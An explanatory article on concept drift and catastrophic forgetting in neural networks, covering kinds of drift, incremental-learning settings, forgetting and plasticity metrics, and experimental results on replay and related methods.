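# Concept drift and catastrophic forgetting: why training on new kinds of data erodes performance on old ones

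## What drift and forgetting are

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of performance on earlier data caused by training a model on later data. It appears when the data change over time, which machine-learning researchers call concept drift. The standard example is an image classifier that labels photographs "cat" or "dog". Suppose its developers train it first on white animals only, then on black animals only. After the first stage, it labels white cats and dogs correctly. After the second, it labels black ones correctly but gets many of the white ones wrong, even though their correct labels have not changed.

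Two problems here are easy to confuse. When black animals first appear, accuracy on them is poor because they differ from the training pictures. For example, the model may have relied on bright outlines against a darker background, and a black cat on a pale sofa reverses that cue. This is a failure to generalise, and it would occur even if the model were frozen. After some training on black animals, accuracy on the white ones falls because the training has changed the model. This is forgetting, which cannot happen in a frozen model. The usual remedy for the first problem, training on black animals, causes the second.

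### Why shuffled data hide the problem

A neural network turns an input, here the brightness values of a picture's pixels, into an output by multiplying, adding and applying simple nonlinear functions, layer after layer. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, and training changes them. Every picture passes through the same weights, and none are reserved for a particular kind of picture, such as white cats.

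The loss measures how wrong the network's answers are on a set of examples, as a single number. For classification it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. If the network gives a picture of a cat a 90% chance of being a cat, the loss on that picture is about 0.11; at 10% it is about 2.3.

A gradient step lowers the loss a little. The training program works out, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew, and then moves every weight a small distance the opposite way:

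w_new = w_old − η · ∇L(w_old)

Here ∇L is the list of those slopes, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the move. The program computes L from the current batch of examples, often a few dozen or a few hundred. Nothing in the formula refers to pictures outside the batch, so if a step that helps with black dogs happens to harm white cats, no term registers the harm. (Even a toy model with a handful of weights shows this when someone works through the numbers.)

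With shuffled data this hardly matters. Each batch contains white and black animals in roughly the proportions of the whole collection. A step that harms white cats raises the loss on white cats, and the white cats in the next few batches push the weights back. If the pictures are sorted by colour, the correction stops because no more white cats turn up. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) make this comparison in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, where a network that loses its first task under sequential training can learn both tasks when the examples are interleaved. So the network has enough capacity. Some setting of the weights handles both colours, but nothing in training on black animals alone steers the network toward it.

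### Kinds of drift

Two distributions describe the data at any given time. The input distribution, P(x), says how often each kind of input appears. The conditional distribution, P(y|x), says how likely each label y is for a given input x; for a clear photograph of a cat it puts nearly everything on "cat". Multiplied together they give the joint distribution P(x, y). Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, count it as concept drift if the joint distribution differs between two times for any x at all:

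there is an x for which P_t0(x, y) ≠ P_t1(x, y)

That covers a lot of ground, and the animals help to divide it up.

A new coat colour changes P(x), the distribution of inputs. Black animals had a probability of about zero and now make up all of the data, while the correct label for each earlier picture stays the same. In *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis*, Lesort, Caccia and Rish (2021) call this domain drift, in which new inputs have existing labels.

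A new species also changes P(x), and it adds a possible label. If a cat-and-dog classifier is then trained on horses, the cats and dogs keep their labels, but the classifier now has three labels to choose from. Lesort and colleagues give the example of a classifier for every known species of frog. A researcher discovers another species and wants to add it to the classifier without having the pictures of all the others.

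A changed labelling rule alters P(y|x). If annotators label photographs of hyenas "dog" because hyenas look like dogs, then switch to "cat" when a zoologist points out that hyenas are more closely related to cats, the same photograph now has a different correct label. This happens in medicine when doctors decide that two diseases they had told apart are one disease.

The new coat and the new species are virtual drift, in which the inputs change but the correct label of every earlier input stays the same. The hyena ruling is real drift, in which the correct label of some earlier input changes, so part of the old knowledge becomes wrong. These definitions come from *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026). Both kinds can happen at once, and real drift can be small. The hyena ruling, for example, doesn't change the label of any cat or dog.

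The two kinds also differ in how easy they are to detect. A large increase in black animals is visible in the pictures alone, but the hyena photographs look the same as before, so detecting that change requires new labels.

Cossu and colleagues split virtual drift further. In the white-to-black case, the new data come entirely from a region of inputs absent from the old data, which they call a pure expansionary drift. If the first stretch had included a few black animals and the second had contained only black animals, they would call it a zoom-in. The classifier would then start with a rough rule for sorting black animals, and the drift would expose its inaccuracy.

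Other authors use "virtual drift" differently. Gama and colleagues trace the term to Widmer and Kubat in 1993, who meant an apparent change that comes from incomplete data when nothing in the world has changed. Some later authors used it for a change in the inputs that moves the decision boundary (the line a classifier draws between the labels), and others for a change that leaves the target concept alone, which is nearly the opposite. The most common textbook definition is that P(x) changes and P(y|x) does not, but this is hard to apply to new inputs. If black cats had zero probability during the white stretch, P(y|x) for a black cat was undefined then, so one cannot say whether it changed. The definition by earlier inputs avoids this problem because it applies only to pictures that had already appeared. It also settles the case of new classes, which *Streaming Continual Learning for Unified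 Adaptive Intelligence in Dynamic Environments* (Giannini, Ziffer and colleagues, 2024) puts in a separate category, "concept evolution".

Drift also has a time course. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi describe a data stream as a mixture whose proportions change, and for the two coat colours their formula comes down to

P_t(x, y) = (1 − π_t) · P_white(x, y) + π_t · P_black(x, y)

where π_t is the share of black animals at time t. If π_t jumps from 0 to 1, the drift is abrupt. If it climbs slowly, with white animals still turning up among the black ones, the drift is gradual. If it later returns to 0, the drift is recurring. A constant π_t is just shuffled data, with no drift at all. Coats that darken through every shade of grey need a whole series of distributions in between, and Gama and colleagues call that incremental drift. Their examples come from industry: a chemical plant that swaps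 one sensor for another with a different calibration has an abrupt drift, and a sensor that slowly wears out produces an incremental one. A single freak reading is neither; it is an outlier, and a model should not adapt to it.

Most experiments on forgetting use abrupt drift, so their training divides into stages during which the data distribution stays fixed. Many papers use "task" or "experience" instead of "stage".

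### What the model must answer

Drift describes the data but not what the model has to do at test time, which greatly affects how hard the problem is. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three settings by whether the model is told which stage a test input comes from and, if not, whether it must infer the stage.

Their worked example is MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, split into five stages of two digits each: 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. In task-incremental learning, the model is given both the image and its stage, so it only has to choose between two digits, such as 2 and 3. Formally, it maps an input and a stage to a label within that stage. Forgetting is then easy to avoid, since a developer can train a separate network for each stage and pick the right one. The interesting problem is how to learn what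 the stages have in common and share it across them.

In domain-incremental learning, the possible answers stay the same throughout, and the model isn't told which stage an input comes from. With the digits, the question might be whether the number is odd or even. The model only has to give the right label, without identifying the stage. Other examples are recognising objects indoors and then outdoors, driving in sunshine and then in snow, and the white and black animals.

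In class-incremental learning, the model must name the digit out of all ten with no hint about the stage, so it has to tell a 1 from a 7 even though no stage contained both. Similarly, an agent that learns cats and dogs first and cows and horses later must tell a cat from a cow in class-incremental learning, but not in task-incremental learning. Cossu and colleagues report that if one simply continues training through the digit pairs, accuracy on the earlier digits drops to almost zero, because the model only answers with the latest pair. They describe forgetting in the domain-incremental setting as usually milder. The cat-or-dog example is therefore a fairly mild form of the problem, and figures from class-incremental benchmarks do not apply to it.

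The same sequence of images can be used in all three settings, so the description "we trained on split MNIST" omits the most important detail, which is the setting used. In the standard versions of all three, the earlier images keep their correct labels, which makes the drift virtual. Cossu and colleagues note that continual-learning research rarely addresses real drift. Most published measurements of forgetting therefore concern the loss of knowledge that was still correct.

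### The experiments of 1989 and 1990

Researchers in the 1980s expected new training to disturb old knowledge only mildly. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues suggested in 1986 that the many small weight changes made for a new task might mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier tasks.

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen tested this in 1989 by training a small network on the 17 "ones" sums, 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and 1 + 2 to 1 + 9, until it got them all right, and then training it on the 17 "twos" sums. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that within one to five passes through the twos, correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. After five more passes they were at 1%, and by the fifteenth pass the network got none right. Two of the sums, 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, were in both sets, but performance dropped even on those in the first passes.

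McCloskey and Cohen's other experiment copied a 1959 study of human memory. Jean Barnes and Benton Underwood had asked people to learn pairs made of a nonsense syllable and an adjective, such as "dax" with "regal", and then to learn new adjectives for the same syllables. The people forgot the first list gradually, and at worst lost about half of it. McCloskey and Cohen's network lost nearly all of it. The network's input included a marker for which list was being tested, so the original adjectives remained the correct answers for the first list, and a network trained on both lists at once learned both. In later vocabulary, this was virtual drift rather than real drift, in a task-incremental setting, which is about the easiest case there is. McCloskey and Cohen tried more hidden units, other learning rates, extra practice on the first list and freezing some of the weights, but none of these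 changes helped enough.

Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, studied forgetting in networks that model recognition memory, the ability to tell whether one has met an item before. He trained the networks on items one after another and then tested retention. The networks quickly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. Their ability to tell studied items from new ones also declined or fluctuated erratically as learning went on, whereas people improve at this with study.

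Both papers trace the cause to the feature that makes neural networks useful, which is that one set of weights serves every input. What a network learns from one cat therefore helps it with the next, but a change made for one input also alters the answers to others. Researchers call the underlying difficulty the stability-plasticity dilemma, a name that goes back to Stephen Grossberg's work in the early 1980s. Plasticity is a model's ability to learn new data, and stability is its ability to keep what it has learned. A lookup table is perfectly stable, since adding an entry leaves the others unchanged, but it has no answer for a cat that is missing from the table. Chen and Liu (2018), in the textbook chapter *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, describe how the dilemma arises in everyday practice. A developer further trains a network that has learned from plenty of labelled data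 on a small new dataset, and gets good results on the new data but worse ones on the old.

Animals may sometimes forget in a similar way, though writers on the subject often say they do not. French described rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, then after 40 again. They took as long to relearn the 40-second interval as they had taken to switch to the 8-second one, much like a network that has lost its first task. Rats that had learned both intervals together could switch between them quickly, which also resembles the networks.

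### Adapting and retaining

Two research fields study learning from changing data, and Giannini and colleagues write that they "have rarely interacted". One of them, data stream research, grew out of work in the 1980s and 1990s on programs that must keep predicting while the world changes, for tasks such as spam filtering, demand forecasting and monitoring industrial sensors. The model typically gets one pass over the data, has little memory and time, and must be ready to predict at any moment. For each new example, it makes a prediction, receives the true label, and then trains on the example. The aim is to adapt quickly, so the model may discard knowledge that drift has made useless for the present data, and relearn it from scratch if the old data return. Many researchers in this field have seen little practical reason to distinguish virtual from real drift, since both call for updating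 the model.

Continual learning grew out of the forgetting experiments, and it aims to preserve a model's performance on earlier data as it trains on new data. The models are mostly deep networks, which may train on each stage's data many times. After every stage, researchers test the model on held-out examples from all earlier stages, and they average the changes in performance into a score called backward transfer.

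The two tests give different results for the white-to-black classifier. The stream test shows a sharp dip when black animals arrive and then a recovery, but it doesn't show the loss on white animals because none appear in the stream by then. The continual-learning test, run at the end of each stage, detects that loss but doesn't show the dip. Both results are correct, and which one matters depends on whether white animals will come back and whether their old labels will still be right when they do. Cossu and colleagues want a single field that measures both adaptation and retention. In their experiments, the popular methods from each side struggled to adapt quickly and retain at the same time.

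## How forgetting is measured

Most measures of forgetting start from a table of test scores. Suppose the cat-or-dog classifier trains on white animals, then black ones, then ginger ones. Its developers hold back some pictures of each colour, and after every stage they record the share that the classifier labels correctly. If a(i, j) is the accuracy on stage i after training through stage j, the scores might look like this:

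| Test pictures | After white | After black | After ginger |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Black | | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Ginger | | | 0.96 |

The diagonal (0.95, 0.94, 0.96) shows the score on each colour right after the classifier trained on it. The entries to the right of the diagonal in each row show the score on the same colour after later training. Testing only on the current data would give a final score of 0.96 and would not reveal any forgetting.

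### Summaries of the score table

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, proposed this table, with the indices the other way round, and two summaries of it that have become standard. Final average accuracy is the mean of the last column over all T stages:

ACC = (1/T) · Σ a(i, T) = (0.55 + 0.70 + 0.96) / 3 = 0.737

Backward transfer, or BWT, is the average change in each earlier stage's score between the end of that stage and the end of training. The sum leaves out the last stage, which has no later training to disturb it:

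BWT = 1/(T − 1) · Σ [a(i, T) − a(i, i)] = [(0.55 − 0.95) + (0.70 − 0.94)] / 2 = −0.32

So the classifier lost an average of 32 percentage points on each earlier colour. A positive BWT would mean that later training had helped with earlier colours. A negative BWT is a problem only if the old labels are still correct. For example, a model that follows the hyena ruling loses points on the old test set until someone relabels the set.

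Cossu and colleagues use a variant of BWT that averages the changes after every drift, not only at the end, which gives −0.33 for the three colours. Another variant, the forgetting measure that Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018) use in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, subtracts the final score from the best earlier score, so forgetting is positive. For the three colours it is 0.32, the same as BWT with the sign reversed, because each colour scored best right after its own stage. The two differ when a score rises after its stage and falls later. In Chaudhry and colleagues' example, accuracy on the first of four stages is 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 after each successive stage. The loss is 0.2 by BWT and 0.3 by the forgetting measure, which includes the loss of the 0.1 gained after the first stage ended. The forgetting measure also tends to be slightly too high on small test sets,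 since the best of several noisy scores is partly luck.

### Forgetting or never having learned

Models that fail in opposite ways can have the same average accuracy. Van de Ven and colleagues compare a model that scores 0% on its first task and 100% on its second with a model that does the reverse, so both average 50%. If the first model initially scored 100% on its first task, its backward transfer (BWT) is −1. The second model's BWT is 0, which indicates no forgetting, even though it learned nothing after its first stage.

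The missing piece is the average of the diagonal, which researchers call learning accuracy. For the three colours it is 0.95. The three summaries fit together exactly:

ACC = learning accuracy + ((T − 1)/T) · BWT = 0.95 + (2/3) · (−0.32) = 0.737

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a network on 20 stages of handwritten digits, each rotated by a different angle. Final accuracy was 0.53 and BWT was −0.08 with one pass over each stage's data, compared with 0.43 and −0.40 with five passes. The formula gives a learning accuracy of about 0.61 for one pass and about 0.81 for five, so the one-pass network forgot little mainly because it had learned little. Twenty small separate networks, one per angle, had a BWT of zero but an average accuracy of only 0.56 after one pass.

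Methods that prevent forgetting often score lower on the diagonal, which is the accuracy on each stage right after training on it. *Sample Compression for Self Certified Continual Learning* (2025) reports diagonal accuracy and forgetting for a large image network trained in stages on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Plain training reached 97.2% on the diagonal and then forgot 97.2 points. A method called iCaRL, which stores selected examples of each class, forgot only 1.5 points but reached 75.8%. Ordinary replay, which mixes stored examples of earlier data into training on new data, reached 95.5% and forgot 17.1 points.

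A low diagonal score can also have more than one cause, because the stage may simply be hard. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore compare each diagonal score with the score of a reference model trained on the data from all stages so far, and call the shortfall intransigence. If the reference model scored 0.97 on ginger animals, the classifier's intransigence there would be 0.01.

In class-incremental learning, some old pictures become harder to label as the list of possible labels grows, even if training has not damaged what the model learned before. *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation on Online Continual Learning* (2023) points out that average forgetting mixes this effect with damage from training.

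### Scores taken during training

In data stream research, a model predicts each example before training on it, so each prediction also tests the model on new data. This is called test-then-train, or prequential, evaluation.

The simplest prequential score is the average over all predictions so far, but it reacts slowly. Suppose a classifier labels 10,000 white animals with 95% accuracy and then gets only half of the first 100 black ones right. The running average slips from 0.950 to 0.946. An average over the last 1,000 predictions falls to 0.905, and an average that restarts when the black animals arrive gives 0.50. Cossu and colleagues use a 1,000-example window and reset it at each drift, which requires knowing when the drift happened. A fading factor doesn't require this. *On the performance of deep learning models for time series classification* (2020) uses a factor of 0.99, so each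 prediction counts 1% less with every new example, and one from 100 examples ago counts about 37% as much as the latest. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) keeps the word "prequential" for the windowed and faded versions, and notes that they still work when only some labels arrive.

A prequential score, whatever its window, does not measure forgetting of data that no longer appear in the stream. Cossu and colleagues measured how large this forgetting can be by training a small network to classify digits as odd or even, with a new pair of digits at each stage. Plain training had better prequential scores than replay, but on test sets from the earlier pairs its BWT was −0.77, against −0.04 for replay. Lesort and colleagues suggest scoring a model on its performance while learning if it will keep learning after release, and on its final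 performance if its developers will freeze it before release.

The score table can miss temporary drops in accuracy between tests. In *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) tested a network on every earlier stage after every update. Their measure, worst-case accuracy, averages the current stage's accuracy with the lowest accuracy on each earlier stage since the network learned it. If the white score had briefly fallen to 0.20 during the black stage, and the black score to 0.30 during the ginger stage, the worst-case accuracy would be (0.20 + 0.30 + 0.96) / 3 = 0.487, while the final average would still be 0.737.

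Final average accuracy and worst-case accuracy can differ far more in real runs. De Lange and colleagues trained a network with replay on photographs of 100 classes, split into 20 stages. Its final average accuracy was 32.9%, but its worst-case accuracy was 4.1%. Scores on old stages collapsed at the start of each new stage and then partly recovered, a pattern they named the stability gap. When they tested only every 1,000 updates, measured worst-case accuracy was 7.1%, because the sparser tests missed some of the lowest points. Frequent testing takes a lot of computation, so they tested on 1,000 examples per stage. *Layerwise Proximal Replay* (2024) reports worst-case accuracy alongside a less pessimistic measure, average anytime accuracy, which is the mean of the average accuracies after every batch.

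### Unbalanced classes

Accuracy misleads when one label is much more common than the others. If 90% of the animals in a stage are cats, a classifier that always answers "cat" scores 0.90. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p₀ − p_c) / (1 − p_c)

Here p₀ is the accuracy, prequential or otherwise, and p_c is the accuracy expected from a guesser that gives each answer as often as the model does but ignores the pictures. For the classifier that always answers "cat", both are 0.90 and κ is 0. A classifier that answers "cat" 90% of the time and gets 95% right has p_c = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so κ is 0.72. Perfect agreement with the correct labels gives a κ of 1, and systematic disagreement gives a negative κ.

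Kappa corrects accuracy for chance agreement, which matters for drifting data because the balance of classes often changes too. A fall in accuracy from 0.90 to 0.70 could come from forgetting, or from the most common class becoming less common, so that guessing it is right less often. According to *A survey on learning from imbalanced data streams* (2022), kappa is good at exposing models that always give the same answer, but it can penalize mistakes on difficult data too heavily.

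### Lost or unreadable knowledge

The score of 0.55 on white animals doesn't show whether the network has lost its knowledge of them or only the means of using it. The layers before the last one turn a picture into a list of numbers called the representation. The last layer, called the readout, turns those numbers into a score for each answer. If the representation still separates white cats from white dogs but the readout now draws the line in the wrong place, the classifier gives wrong answers even though the representation contains the information it needs.

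A linear probe distinguishes damage to the readout from damage to the representation. The researcher freezes everything before the readout, fits a new readout to labelled pictures from the earlier stages, and tests again. If the white score rises from 0.55 to 0.93, the damage was mostly in the old readout. If it rises only to 0.60, the representation has probably lost the distinction or no longer holds it in a form that a linear layer can use.

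The probe need not be linear. *Improving Representational Continuity via Continued Pretraining* (2023) uses three kinds: one that labels a picture by its nearest neighbours in the frozen representation, a linear one, and one that trains the whole network further on a little old data. A good score on the last is the weakest evidence that anything survived, since the extra training can rebuild what the network had lost. Even a linear probe learns from labels, and ears and muzzles look much alike in any colour, so a network never trained on white animals might score fairly well. A fair test therefore compares the probe's score with the score it gets on a network trained only on black and ginger animals.

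Researchers can also look for hidden knowledge by measuring relearning speed. They resume training on white animals and count the updates until accuracy returns to 0.95. Van de Ven and colleagues treat easier relearning as a form of transfer between tasks, even when the score has not improved. This test needs the same control, because a network that already knows black cats and dogs will learn white ones quickly whether or not it has seen them before.

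### Loss of plasticity

A network can forget without losing plasticity, the ability to learn new things. The CIFAR-10 network with plain training learned every stage well but lost nearly all of what it had learned. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) notes that a network might also keep its old abilities while becoming less able to gain new ones. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) showed that standard networks trained on long sequences of tasks could end up learning no better than shallow ones.

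A falling diagonal in the score table could indicate lost plasticity only if the stages are equally hard. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, avoided this problem by repeatedly giving their models the same new task. They trained language models with 5 million to 314 million weights (not counting the word embeddings) on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) each. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how fast its loss fell, and discarded the copy, so Vietnamese was always new to the model. The two smallest models learned it more slowly after every additional cycle. A model with 83 million weights began to learn it more slowly only after the seventh cycle, and every size slowed eventually.

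Some plasticity loss also appeared when the languages came in a constant mixture, with no drift, but drift seems to make it worse. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found in four benchmarks that networks stay plastic for much longer when the task changes gradually than when it changes abruptly.

It is less clear whether the two problems share a cause. Zhu and Jin (2026), in *Why Do Neural Networks Forget*, argue that forgetting comes from collapse, in which a network's activations or weights shrink into a few dimensions. They measure collapse with effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions a matrix uses. It equals exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where the pᵢ are the matrix's singular values (the strengths of its separate directions) scaled to sum to 1. Ten equally strong directions give an effective rank of 10, and a single dominant one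 gives a value near 1.

The study tested four kinds of network on images of digits and on photographs, with each dataset split into stages. In a simple network with plain training, the effective rank of the activations fell from about 45 after the second stage to about 12 after the fourth, while forgetting rose sharply. Replay kept the rank high and forgetting low. A third method, which trains the network to keep matching its own earlier answers, reduced forgetting and held the rank of the activations steady, but the rank of the weights kept falling. This would be consistent with a network that still gives its old answers while losing capacity to learn new tasks.

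The evidence that collapse drives forgetting is correlational, though. Zhu and Jin did not change the rank by itself to see whether forgetting followed. One of their recurrent networks had a low activation rank throughout and still forgot less than the simple network. They also did not test transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

*Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a language model's error signal reaches its earlier layers. When the model makes a wrong prediction, an error signal g passes back through the readout's weights w, and the fraction that gets through is the average of |wᵀg|² / |g|². During training on about 100 million tokens of biomedical text, this fraction fell for mathematics, programming and general questions, and the model learned them more and more slowly. The fraction stayed fairly steady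 for biomedical text. Restoring the readout's original weights recovered part of the lost speed, and the settings where the fraction had fallen furthest tended to gain most (a rank correlation of 0.83).

The same readout also affects how much an update on one example changes the answer to another, so Ren and colleagues treat forgetting and plasticity loss as two outcomes of one process. Their reset supports the part of that claim about plasticity loss. The reset is useful for diagnosis but not as a fix, because restoring the readout erases what it learned from the biomedical text.

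Replay may help with both forgetting and loss of plasticity. In *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning*, Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025) found that plasticity loss disappeared in regression, classification and policy-evaluation tasks when a transformer processed the stored examples. They conjecture that the transformer adapts by using those examples as context. If so, the mechanism differs from that of ordinary replay, which protects old knowledge by continuing to train the weights on stored examples.

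## When the change adds to old knowledge and when it contradicts it

Whether forgetting is a fault depends largely on the kind of drift. Cossu and colleagues compared virtual drift with real drift by exposing the same learners to both, using the same handwritten digits.

### One network, two kinds of drift

The virtual-drift runs were the odd-or-even experiment, with a new pair of digits at each of five stages. In the real-drift runs, all ten digits appeared in every stage and only the labelling rule changed. The five rules were, in order, whether the digit was even, greater than 4, a multiple of 3, prime (counting 1 as prime), and between 2 and 5. The network's input did not include the rule. For a picture of a 7, the correct answers across the five stages are no, yes, no, yes, no.

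Cossu and colleagues trained the network, which had one hidden layer of 512 units, in a single pass over the data. They did this in three ways: plainly, with replay from a memory of 500 images, and with A-GEM, which adjusts each update so that it does not raise the loss on stored examples. They also tested an adaptive random forest, a collection of decision trees with built-in drift detectors that is popular in data stream research. They averaged results over ten runs with different orders of digits or rules. They measured performance with Cohen's kappa and, after every stage, averaged it over the current test set and all earlier ones.

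| Method | Virtual drift: average kappa | Virtual drift: BWT | Real drift: average kappa | Real drift: BWT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.46 | −0.77 | 0.24 | −1.00 |
| Replay | 0.94 | −0.04 | 0.27 | −0.85 |
| A-GEM | 0.89 | −0.13 | 0.24 | −0.99 |
| Adaptive random forest | 0.40 | −0.83 | 0.24 | −1.06 |

Under real drift, all four methods lose far more than replay and A-GEM did under virtual drift. A perfect learner would get much the same scores, so the losses don't show that the methods failed. Suppose a model learns each new rule perfectly, and "yes" is the same output under all five. On an old test set, it is right only where the old and new rules agree. "Even" and "prime" agree on just two digits, 2 and 9, which gives a kappa of −0.6. The mean kappa over all ten pairs of rules is about −0.17, so this learner has a BWT of about −1.17 and an average kappa of 0.22. (If "odd"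 counts as the "yes" answer, the figures are about −1.0 and 0.33.) Plain training had similar scores, with a BWT of −1.00 and an average kappa of 0.24.

Replay didn't succeed either, despite its smaller loss of 0.85. If a method scores about equally well on the current rule at the end of every stage, that score is the average kappa minus two thirds of the BWT, or about 0.91 for plain training and 0.84 for replay. The average score on old rules is then about −0.09 for plain training and −0.01 for replay. So replay raised performance on the old rules from slightly worse than guessing to guessing, but lost some accuracy on the current rule. The prequential scores are consistent with this, since replay had trouble learning each new rule, while plain training and A-GEM did equally well and the forest did best.

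### Why outdated labels pull against new ones

When the new rule contradicts the old one, replay works against learning the new rule because the loss penalizes the network for applying it to stored examples. Suppose the old rule labelled a 7 "no" and the new rule labels it "yes". Let p be the network's probability for "yes", computed from a score z as p = 1/(1 + e^−z). The new example has loss −log p, which pushes z up with strength 1 − p. The stored example has loss −log(1 − p), which pushes z down with strength p. When p is 0.9, the upward push is 0.1 and the downward push is 0.9, so the stored example pushes back harder as the network gets better at following the new rule. With equal numbers of old and new 7s, the pushes balance at p = 0.5, where the network favours neither label.

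Only examples whose labels have changed cause this conflict. After the hyena ruling, stored examples of cats and dogs still help, and only those of hyenas do harm. Cossu and colleagues call the part of the input space that a drift affects its influence zone, and note that a mild real drift may leave most old knowledge valid. In principle, a developer can relabel or delete the affected examples and keep the rest.

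Wrong labels can do the same damage without any drift. In malware research, labels for new files are often unreliable at first and improve over the following months. *SEED* (2026), which presents a malware detector, reports that adding such files to the replay memory early significantly reduced performance, because replay repeatedly trains the model on the same wrong labels. The detector therefore waits one, three or eleven months before adding a file to the memory.

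### Old examples that are correct but no longer useful

Some old examples stop being useful even though their labels are still correct. *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment* (Ashrafee, Kozal and colleagues, 2026) studies classes that return with a different appearance. In one of its benchmarks, a network learns the ten classes of CIFAR-10 in five stages of two classes each. At the second and fourth stages, the earlier classes return with their pixels rearranged, and tests from then on use the rearranged pictures. The original photographs are still labelled correctly, so this is virtual drift, but the earlier classes no longer appear in that form.

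Adaptive Memory Realignment refreshes the replay memory in three steps. A detector compares the stored examples of a class with the incoming ones. If they differ enough, the method deletes the stored examples of that class and fills the space with newly labelled ones. The table gives final accuracy on all ten classes for ordinary replay, in percent.

| Training | Memory of 500 pictures | Memory of 5,000 pictures |
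|---|---|---|
| No drift | 34.4 | 66.2 |
| Two drifts, no adaptation | 29.3 | 36.1 |
| Two drifts, memory refreshed | 49.3 | 65.3 |
| Two drifts, full retraining on the changed classes | 46.9 | 63.2 |

Refreshing matched full retraining while needing only 125 new labels per class with the small memory and 1,250 with the large one, compared with 5,000 for full retraining.

The comparison doesn't isolate the harm from stale examples, though. The network without adaptation received no labelled examples of the rearranged pictures, so its low score also reflects a failure to generalise. Keeping the old examples and adding new ones would have separated the two effects. With the small memory, refreshing even beat the run without drift, probably because the network trained on the old classes again.

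Ashrafee and colleagues also observed that drift lowered the score more with the larger memory, by about 30 points compared with 5 for the smaller one. They suggest that a large memory keeps reinforcing outdated features. It is also possible that the network with the small memory had already forgotten most of what drift could damage. The network with the larger memory still scored higher after both drifts.

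Their theoretical argument has a similar limit. If G_old and G_new are the average gradients on the old and new versions of a class, and α is the share of its stored examples that the method has replaced, the combined gradient is

(1 + α) · G_new + (1 − α) · G_old

At α = 1 it points exactly along G_new, which Ashrafee and colleagues call optimal. They measure success by agreement with G_new, so this is optimal for the new pictures. If the ordinary photographs came back, the network would need the deleted examples.

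Natural changes can also be much milder than rearranged pixels. With photographs from about 2004–2005 used for training and photographs from 2012–2014 for the later tests, ordinary replay without adaptation scored 44.3%, compared with 45.0% without drift. Refreshing raised the score to 51.5%, and full retraining raised it to 47.5%. With another replay method, however, full retraining scored 59.3% and refreshing 53.0%.

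### Damage that shows only after later training

Keeping old examples does not guarantee that a network keeps the right knowledge from them. Guo, Chen and Yu gave an early demonstration in *Out-of-distribution forgetting* (2023). They trained a network on the ten digits one at a time, with a method that steers each update away from directions important to earlier digits. In 90% of the training pictures of a 3, they set a four-pixel square in one corner to a faint grey. The test pictures had no square.

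Right after training on 3s with squares added to the pictures, a network recognised 92.9% of clean 3s, compared with 99.5% for a control network trained on clean pictures. Once both networks had trained on all ten digits in stages, the first recognised 51.9% of clean 3s and the control 89.3%. Their accuracy on the other digits was almost the same. Training on all ten digits together, with the same squares on the 3s, did little harm, so most of the loss came from the later stages.

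Guo and colleagues think the network used the square as a cue for "3", so the method protected the square, but not the digit's shape, from later training. The timing of the losses fits this account. In a version that replaced the square with slight, deliberately misleading changes across the picture, accuracy on clean 3s fell from 88.6% to 50.6% when the network learned 5s, and from 37.9% to 24.8% when it learned 8s. In a separate small classifier, 5s and 8s overlapped with clean 3s more than other digits did. A method that gives each class its own part of the network showed no such effect. The loss also shrank when the network first learned to put random noise into an eleventh class, and accuracy on clean 3s was then 85.2% at the end of training.

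Later work found a similar hidden loss in robot control. Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, trained Pi0, a large pretrained model that turns camera images and instructions into arm movements, on four series of tasks, with replay of 1,000 stored frames per task. There was practically no forgetting on the original scenes, where the average loss in success rate on earlier tasks was between −0.04 and 0.03. When they changed the lighting, the camera angle, the robot's starting position or the wording of the instruction, among other things, the average losses on the same tasks were 0.40, 0.48, 0.42 and 0.16 in the four series, and success often fell to about zero after one or two further tasks.

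The model had done worse on the altered scenes from the start, but later training made the gap much wider. The stored frames came only from the original scenes, so replay may have protected only the skills those scenes required. A developer who tests only on scenes like the stored ones would conclude that the model had kept all its old skills.

### Finding out which kind of drift has occurred

In the digit experiments, Cossu and colleagues gave the continual-learning methods the end point of each stage. Outside experiments, developers usually have to detect a drift themselves and then identify its kind, because replay helps when the change adds to old knowledge and hinders when the change contradicts it.

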